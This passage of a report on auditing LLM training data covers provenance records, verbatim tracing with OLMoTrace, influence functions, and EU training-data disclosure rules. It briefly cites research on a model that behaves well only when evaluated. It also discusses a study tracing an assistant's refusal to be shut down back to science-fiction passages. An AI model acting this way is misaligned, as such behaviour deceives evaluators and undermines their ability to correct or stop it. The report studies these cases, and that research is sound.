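If reading a document cannot reveal the trait, an auditor can examine the model that wrote it. The Nature paper recommends that safety evaluations consider where models and training data come from, and Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking the source of generated text and testing the source model directly. A useful record would include the model's name, the checkpoint its developers built it from, and any system prompt it was given. In the dolphin experiment, the system prompt alone would have revealed the problem. Knowing the checkpoint, an auditor could give most attention to text from models that share a starting checkpoint with the model being trained.

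The record would also have to cover models that select text. Hu and colleagues used a small OLMo model to score 740,000 existing pairs of replies by how well each pair agreed with a prompt describing an extremely sycophantic assistant, and kept 25,000. Training on the selected pairs made models more sycophantic, including models unrelated to the scoring model. The scoring model had written none of the replies, so a record of who wrote them would not have shown its influence. Developers also use models as quality filters to select pretraining text, but this experiment does not show that those filters pass on traits.

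Developers can keep such records for text they generate themselves, but a web page seldom states whether a model wrote it, or which one. Testing the source model may also fail. Cloud and colleagues are especially concerned about a model that behaves well during evaluations and badly elsewhere, because it could pass its tests and still write the training data for its successor.

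## Tracing one answer back to training documents

An auditor can also use data attribution, which starts from a single answer and looks for the training documents that contributed to it. Searching for documents that match the answer's wording often turns up different documents than estimating how much each one influenced the answer.

OLMoTrace is a public tool that takes an answer from one of the Allen Institute's OLMo models and highlights phrases that occur word for word in that model's training data, including its midtraining and post-training text. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMoTrace* that the search takes 4.46 seconds on average for answers of about 458 tokens.

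### An index for trillions of tokens

OLMoTrace follows earlier tools for examining corpora that are too large to read. For *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues built a program that counts features of every document, such as its length and web domain, and a search index that lists the documents containing each word. They used both to compare ten corpora and found that about half of RedPajama's documents and more than 60 per cent of the Pile's were duplicates. Duplicates make it harder to trace a passage to one source.

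Long phrases need a different index. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a suffix array, which sorts a text's suffixes alphabetically. A suffix is everything from one position to the end. The string "aabaca" has six, which sort as "a", "aabaca", "abaca", "aca", "baca" and "ca". The array stores only their starting positions: 6, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. Suffixes that begin the same way are next to each other, so a program can count a phrase by finding the first and last suffixes that begin with it. Here the first four suffixes begin with "a", so "a" occurs four times.

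Infini-gram does this with tokens instead of letters. It finds a phrase by repeatedly halving the sorted list, and about 42 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion entries. The index needs 7 bytes per token, or about 32 terabytes for a corpus of that size, and can stay on disk.

The sorted order can also be used to find partial matches. A search for "abc" ends between "abaca" and "aca", and the longest match must be with one of these neighbours, in this case "ab" from "abaca". OLMoTrace can therefore find the longest match starting at any given point in an answer with one search.

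### What counts as a match

OLMoTrace runs this search from every position in the answer. A matching phrase, or span, may not continue past the end of a sentence or line, cut a word in half, or lie inside a longer match. To pick out distinctive spans, the tool multiplies the frequencies of each span's tokens and keeps the spans with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each span and ranks them by BM25, a standard search score that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

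In one example, an OLMo model wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". The tool found this wording in the training data and displayed the documents containing it, most with a link to the original web page. A user can then judge whether the source is reliable.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) includes an answer about Celine Dion in which one span matching the training data ends with "she won the 1988" and the next begins with "Eurovision Song Contest". If the whole sentence had occurred in the training data, the tool would have shown a single span, so the model did not copy the sentence from any one document.

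### Why matching words are weak evidence of influence

A document can share an answer's wording without having influenced it, and Liu and Blanton's team, which built OLMoTrace, warns users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the answer. The tool keeps about 23 spans for an answer of average length, even when the wording is ordinary. Human-written text also matches large corpora. The infini-gram team removed documents from the Pile that overlapped heavily with a set of human-written texts, then compared those texts with the rest. For the median token in the texts, the six tokens before it still occurred together somewhere in the Pile. An auditor should therefore check whether a model's answer matches its training corpus more than a person's answer to the same question does.

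Documents can also influence an answer without sharing its wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name broke a match into shorter pieces that many other programs also contained, so for longer excerpts the true source often dropped from first place in the ranking. A paraphrased opinion would be at least as hard to trace.

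Verbatim matching works especially poorly for short verdicts. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by OLMo 2 32B and found that 86 per cent of the copied tokens were in the model's reasoning, 12 per cent in its explanation and about 1 per cent in its decision. The low figure for decisions does not show that they were independent of the training text, because a decision is much shorter than the reasoning for it. A word like "wrong" also occurs in so many documents that a match would reveal nothing.

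### Influence functions

Influence functions come from statistics and estimate what would happen to an answer if one training document had slightly more weight. They use the model's loss, which is low when the model gives the answer a high probability. For a document d and an answer a,

score(d, a) = ∇L(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d).

The query gradient, ∇L(a), lists how much the loss on the answer would change if each model weight rose slightly. The document gradient, ∇L(d), does the same for the loss on the document. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, reduces the effect of weight changes that would sharply raise that average loss. A positive score means that emphasizing the document more in training would make the answer more likely. In a corpus of N documents, one extra copy should lower the loss on the answer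 by about score ÷ N.

The "he" and "she" example from the start of this report is small enough to check by hand. Suppose 100 documents each contain the same phrase, followed by "he" in 80 and "she" in 20. The model has a single weight, the probability of "he", and training sets it to 0.8. The loss on "he" is −log 0.8, and its gradient is −1 ÷ 0.8 = −1.25. For "she" the gradient is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. The Hessian is one number, 0.8 ÷ 0.8² + 0.2 ÷ 0.2² = 6.25. For the answer "he", the scores are therefore

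"he" document: (−1.25 × −1.25) ÷ 6.25 = 0.25

"she" document: (−1.25 × 5) ÷ 6.25 = −1.

An extra "he" document should lower the loss by 0.25 ÷ 100 = 0.0025, and an extra "she" document should raise it by 0.01. Retraining on 101 documents gives almost exactly these changes. A "she" document has four times the effect of a "he" document because the model gave "she" a lower probability.

The exact calculation is impossible for a large model because the Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, or 64 quintillion entries for 8 billion weights. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces about 281 trillion entries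 with two matrices of about 17 million each. They also added a small constant to make the matrix invertible, used only one type of layer, and searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. Grosse and colleagues explain that the practical version estimates a narrower quantity, which is how the finished model would change if it learned the document while its weights and other outputs stayed close to their current values. They checked their approximation against this quantity, not against full retraining.

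### More abstract influence in larger models

Grosse and colleagues applied the method to four models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. In one test answer, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it wanted "to continue existing and learning". For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but were about subjects like bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction story in which a ship's computer called Hal does not want its crew to leave. Another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert.

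These passages fit the idea that models learn from fiction how an AI talks about shutdown. However, the team did not retrain a model without them, and the answer came from an assistant larger than the pretrained models they examined. They also set aside passages whose influence was concentrated in a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, so the examples may look more coherent than the full list.

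Many passages influenced each answer, and no single one explained it. In the 22-billion-weight model, the most influential 1 per cent of passages accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the answer. In a search of five million passages, that 1 per cent would be 50,000 passages.

### Stating a fact and influencing an answer

A document that states a fact may have little influence on a model's answer about it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion weights on C4 and searched all 365 million passages for those that influenced its answers. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers and scales it to length 1, so that long passages do not automatically dominate. The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes.

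"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" compares TrackStar, which estimates how much each training passage influenced an answer, with BM25, which matches words, on about 5,400 factual questions. BM25 found a passage stating the fact among its top ten for 84.5 per cent of the questions, and TrackStar for 51.5 per cent. One more training step on a single TrackStar passage raised the finished model's probability of the correct answer by 2.11 percentage points on average, compared with 0.83 for a BM25 passage. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, training on a sentence known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for a sentence chosen by TrackStar.

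Some of the influential passages gave indirect evidence. For a question about a man's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. Others made an answer more likely in general. When the model wrongly answered that "Présent" was in English, one influential page repeated many times that an entry was "only available in English".

The comparison favours TrackStar, because TrackStar measures something close to the similarity between the two gradients, and a single training step changes an answer roughly in proportion to that similarity. The test also starts from a finished model, so it shows which passages would change the model now. These may differ from the passages the model first learned the answer from, because a passage that it learned from early in training may have little further effect by the end.

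In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught it each one. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that the attribution method EK-FAC recovered fell from 70 to 45 per cent. For another method, TRAK, it fell from about 90 per cent to below 10.

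Part of the reason is that the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives to the correct token. At p = 0.99, this factor makes the gradient 100 times smaller. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and scored each document by its few most influential tokens instead of all of them, which improved recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points. Without such a correction, influence functions may be least reliable for the views a corpus repeats most often.

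### Checking the estimates by retraining

The team that traced bias in word vectors could remove documents and retrain, but retraining a language model takes far more computation. Influence functions estimate a document's effect without retraining, though early results were discouraging. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that they performed poorly in most of its tests. The paper attributes this to the approximations the method uses, incomplete training, and changes in a model's weights that do not always change its behaviour.

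Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Under the Influence*. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. When only the first model gave the right answer, they tested whether influence functions picked out the removed sentences. For one pattern, as in "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten top-ranked sentences contained it. For reflexives such as "himself", the figure was at most 30 per cent, though some of the other top-ranked sentences were also relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

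Facts were harder to trace. For models trained on Wikipedia, only 19 per cent of the top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and 66 per cent mentioned just one. Scaling every gradient to the same length may have contributed, because it favours short fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23."

The retraining supports the idea that models learn facts partly from text that does not state them. The full Wikipedia model got roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that its corpus mentioned often enough right. The second model, trained without the relevant sentences, failed on only 261 of these. It may have answered some of the rest correctly because the filter missed unusual names, or because it could guess from a list of possible answers. The team trained each model only once, so chance may also have affected the results.

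There is less evidence about attitudes and values, and most of it comes from fine-tuning. *f-INE* (2025) describes a test in which 50 biased examples make a model express a negative opinion of Joe Biden, so the source of the opinion is known. *Concept Influence* (2026) looks for examples that strengthen a trait such as sycophancy, using the model's internal activations instead of its loss on one answer. Filtering Qwen2.5-7B's fine-tuning data this way reduced sycophancy more than filtering it with ordinary influence functions did.

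The closest test in pretraining concerns toxic language. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Coalson and colleagues on a model with 160 million weights. Removing the 10 per cent of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10 per cent. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33 per cent but made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text.

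Scores for individual tokens worked much better. Coalson's team corrected for words that toxic and harmless text share, then penalised the model during pretraining for predicting the most influential 2 per cent of tokens. Toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level. This does not show that those tokens had caused most of the toxicity, because the penalty trained the model to avoid them rather than just leaving them out of training.

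### Beliefs that rest on millions of documents

A model's political lean probably comes from a large number of training documents. If a million documents together raised the log-probability of an answer by 1, each would contribute about a millionth on average. Retraining without one of them would not reveal its effect, because a different random seed would change the log-probability far more.

Auditors can instead estimate the effect of a group of documents, but adding up the individual scores can be misleading. For the earlier example of 100 documents about "he" and "she", the table compares the change in the loss on "he" that the scores predict with the change after retraining.

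| Documents removed | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 "he" | +0.0025 | +0.0025 |
| 20 "he" | +0.05 | +0.06 |
| 60 "he" | +0.15 | +0.47 |
| 40 "he" and 10 "she" | 0 | 0 |

The prediction works for removing one document but is only a third of the true effect for removing 60. Each removal makes the remaining "he" documents more important, and the individual scores do not include this effect. Redundant documents cause the same problem in real corpora, since removing one copy of an article matters little while the others remain. *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining* (2025) therefore trains a model to predict the joint effect of pairs of documents, then extends the method to larger groups. *TiKMiX* (2025) combines the gradients of a whole domain, such as one kind of website, to estimate its influence with little compute.

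The choice of groups matters as much as the calculation. In the last row of the table, the removed documents have the same four-to-one ratio as the whole corpus, so their combined influence is zero. Similarly, if every website in a corpus leaned equally far to the left, removing any one of them would leave the lean unchanged, so an audit by source would attribute the lean to none of them. Grouping by source also produces very small groups in a varied corpus. Elazar and colleagues found that the most common website in C4 supplied less than 0.05 per cent of the corpus's pages.

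Grouping by topic has a similar weakness. Documents about immigration include arguments on both sides, and Matlin and colleagues warn that broad categories can hide opposing effects. Grouping documents by the position they take would be more informative, and Ceron's team has already labelled samples of several open corpora by position. An auditor could estimate how the documents for and against a policy each affect a model's answers about it, then check the estimates by training small models, leaving out one group at a time. Any errors in the position labels would put documents in the wrong groups.

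## What the EU's training-data summaries disclose

Corpus audits, data attribution and retraining all require the training text, and the companies behind the most widely used models keep theirs private. Outside auditors therefore depend on what the law requires companies to publish. The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even a free and open one, to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. This rule took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

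### What the template asks for

Developers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers every stage from pretraining to post-training. For text, developers choose one of three size ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. They must describe the languages in the data, especially the EU's official ones, and should mention regional or demographic characteristics if that information is readily available. They then answer questions about six kinds of source.

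| Source | What developers must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | A name and link for each one larger than 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text or images, and a general description of the rest |
| Private datasets | For licensed data, only whether they used any and of what type; for other private data, the names if publicly known and otherwise a general description |
| Websites they crawled | The crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and a list of the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
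| User data | Whether they used any, and which products collected it |
| Synthetic data | The names of the models that wrote it, if those are on the market, and information about any others |
| Other sources | A description, for example of scanned books or examples written by people |

Small companies can list the top 5 per cent of their domains or the top 1,000, whichever is fewer.

The domain list covers only sites that a developer crawled itself or paid someone to crawl. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer that got all its web pages from there would have to name Common Crawl but would not have to list any domains.

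Developers also don't have to disclose much about filtering. If they use part of a public dataset, they must describe their "general approach" to selecting it. They must also explain how they respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content, but the question about illegal content excludes "data selection practices" meant to make a model more capable. They do not have to disclose how much a quality filter removed, which examples of good text it learned from, or the proportions of the final mix. The European Commission left out such details to protect trade secrets.

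The Commission mentions bias among the form's purposes, and hopes that companies building on a model will use the summary to assess the diversity of the data and guard against discrimination. Most of the detailed questions, though, are more useful to copyright holders.

### What developers have published

The leading companies were slow to comply. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* and found only five, including a Microsoft document that resembled the form but that Microsoft did not present as one. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before the Commission could begin to enforce the rule. Two of the three researchers work at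 the AI Accountability Lab, whose online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but have none.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long. OpenAI trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, with "strong English coverage". Common Crawl is the only dataset the company names. The form requires a list of domains, but OpenAI gives categories, such as research repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". OpenAI says its crawled data dates back to about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded, so some of it presumably came from someone else's crawl. The company lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed internal and third-party models as sources of synthetic data.

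Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is similar. It also puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens, and it names some of the languages, including English, Chinese, Basque and Breton. Anthropic names Common Crawl and mentions datasets from GitHub and HuggingFace, but does not identify those datasets. Its list of domains consists of categories such as mathematics sites and the endings ".com", ".org" and ".net". Anthropic says its synthetic data came from "large language models" and other types of model, without naming any.

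These answers are typical. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled. Most developers that used Common Crawl did not identify the release, so an auditor could not look up which pages it contained.

The lab grades summaries for transparency and usefulness by scoring up to 242 details. GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5's got a C and a D+, and the summary for Apertus, an open Swiss model, got an A and an A+. A high grade does not always mean that an auditor learns much, because the lab leaves out questions that do not apply. The image company Bria got an A for usefulness partly because it used only licensed data, about which the form requires very little.

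The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules and contacted developers that had not published a summary. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

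### Would a complete summary have revealed the skews?

Even if a developer filled in every field properly, an auditor might still be unable to detect most of the skews described in earlier sections. FineWeb-Edu, for example, has about a thirtieth of FineWeb's share of documents flagged as African American Language, but a developer could truthfully describe the language of both as English, leaving out dialect. The names of public datasets would help more, because an auditor could download FineWeb-Edu and count the flagged documents if a developer had trained on it. But if the developer had run a similar filter on Common Crawl, the summary would list only Common Crawl and perhaps mention a preference for educational pages.

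An auditor could get some evidence of a corpus's political leaning by comparing its domain list with published ratings of news outlets. But developers do not have to disclose how much text each site supplied. Suppose two companies crawl the same 20 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning outlets. One takes 1,000 articles from each outlet, and the other takes 1,000 from each left-leaning outlet and 100 from each right-leaning one. If all 40 outlets make both lists, the lists will look the same, although the second company has ten left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one. A list also would not show that a corpus has a strong political leaning on environmental protection but almost none on migration, as RefinedWeb does.

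The shorter list for small companies could also leave out most of the text. The most common website in C4 supplied less than 0.05 per cent of its pages, so the 1,000 largest sites together supplied less than half of the pages.

Copied state news would be even harder to find this way, because only about 12 per cent of the matching documents in CulturaX were on known government or news domains. A developer who got the documents from Common Crawl would not have to list even those domains. An auditor could at least learn from the description of languages that the corpus contains Chinese, which is a reason to compare the model's answers in Chinese and English.

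The form is most useful for text written by other models. An auditor who knows which models wrote it can test them for unusual traits and check whether those models are related to the new one. However, developers do not have to disclose the system prompts they used, and a system prompt produced the preference for owls in the subliminal learning experiment. Developers can also leave out models that only "clean or enrich data". This exception probably covers a model that selects training examples without writing any, although such a model can make others more sycophantic. No developer can name every model whose text it collects from the web.

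### Laws that deal with bias more directly

Article 10 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their datasets for possible biases and to take steps to prevent and reduce them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists sorting job applications, marking exams and scoring credit as examples of high-risk uses. Article 10 does not require developers to publish what they find. It applies to the system built for a high-risk use, and a company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model may never see that model's pretraining corpus.

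Article 10 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment published that July, postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The duty to publish summaries was already in force, and the amendment rolled back no such duties, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment. The amendment also added Article 4a (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*), which lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

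California's Training Data Transparency Act has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data since 1 January 2026. The summary must cover twelve categories, including how developers cleaned and filtered the data (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*). The cleaning and filtering requirement is broader than the EU's questions about filtering, but OpenAI's disclosure still describes its sources only in general terms, such as publicly available internet sources and licensed datasets. US federal procurement rules focus on how models behave. Under Executive Order 14319, issued in July 2025, agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. Vendors can meet the order's transparency requirement with documents such as system prompts and evaluation results, so an agency could approve a model without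 learning anything about its training data.

### How much should developers disclose?

Developers have a reasonable case for keeping some details private. Choosing and cleaning data is now one of the main costs of training a model, and a competitor could copy a published method for free. Elon Musk's company xAI argues that the California law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI has appealed.

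Disclosure can also invite lawsuits. Orr notes that copyright litigation has encouraged developers to be secretive, and people who publish their data have had to withdraw it. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) cites GEITje, a Dutch model whose developer took it down after complaints about its training text. There is also a security argument against disclosure, because a propagandist could use a list of crawled sites to choose where to plant text. That argument is weaker, since anyone can already look up which sites Common Crawl covers.

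Critics of the EU form want much more detail. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* objects that the Commission chose broad ranges over exact figures for the size and composition of datasets. Orr argues that even a full list of a dataset's contents would not be enough, because outsiders also need to know why developers chose those contents and how their crawlers select pages. The evidence on quality filters supports Orr, since two developers can start with the same crawl and end up with very different shares of text in a given dialect.

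Independent auditors could address many of these concerns by running agreed measurements inside the company, such as dialect shares and stance scores, and publishing only the results. Knowing that a corpus scores −0.49 on free-market policies would hardly help a competitor copy it. The auditors would also need to read samples of the documents, because a classifier's raw count can be several times too high. This arrangement would help copyright holders less, because they want to know whether a developer used their particular work.

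Other developers avoid the conflict by training only on text they can publish. Common Corpus, assembled by the French company Pleias, contains about 2 trillion tokens of text and code that is either out of copyright or openly licensed. Each document is labelled with its language and collection, and the vast majority also have a source address and licence. Two small models that Langlais and colleagues trained on it performed about as well as others of their size. But recent large models were trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens, and Common Corpus shares less than 2 per cent of pages with the 1,000 biggest sites in FineWeb. Auditing it would therefore reveal little about a commercial model trained on the web.

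A well-documented corpus can still be unbalanced. Many of the books and newspapers in Common Corpus date from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and probably reflect the attitudes of their time towards women and colonised peoples. But the records for these texts include the year of publication, so an auditor could remove the older ones, retrain a small model and measure the difference.
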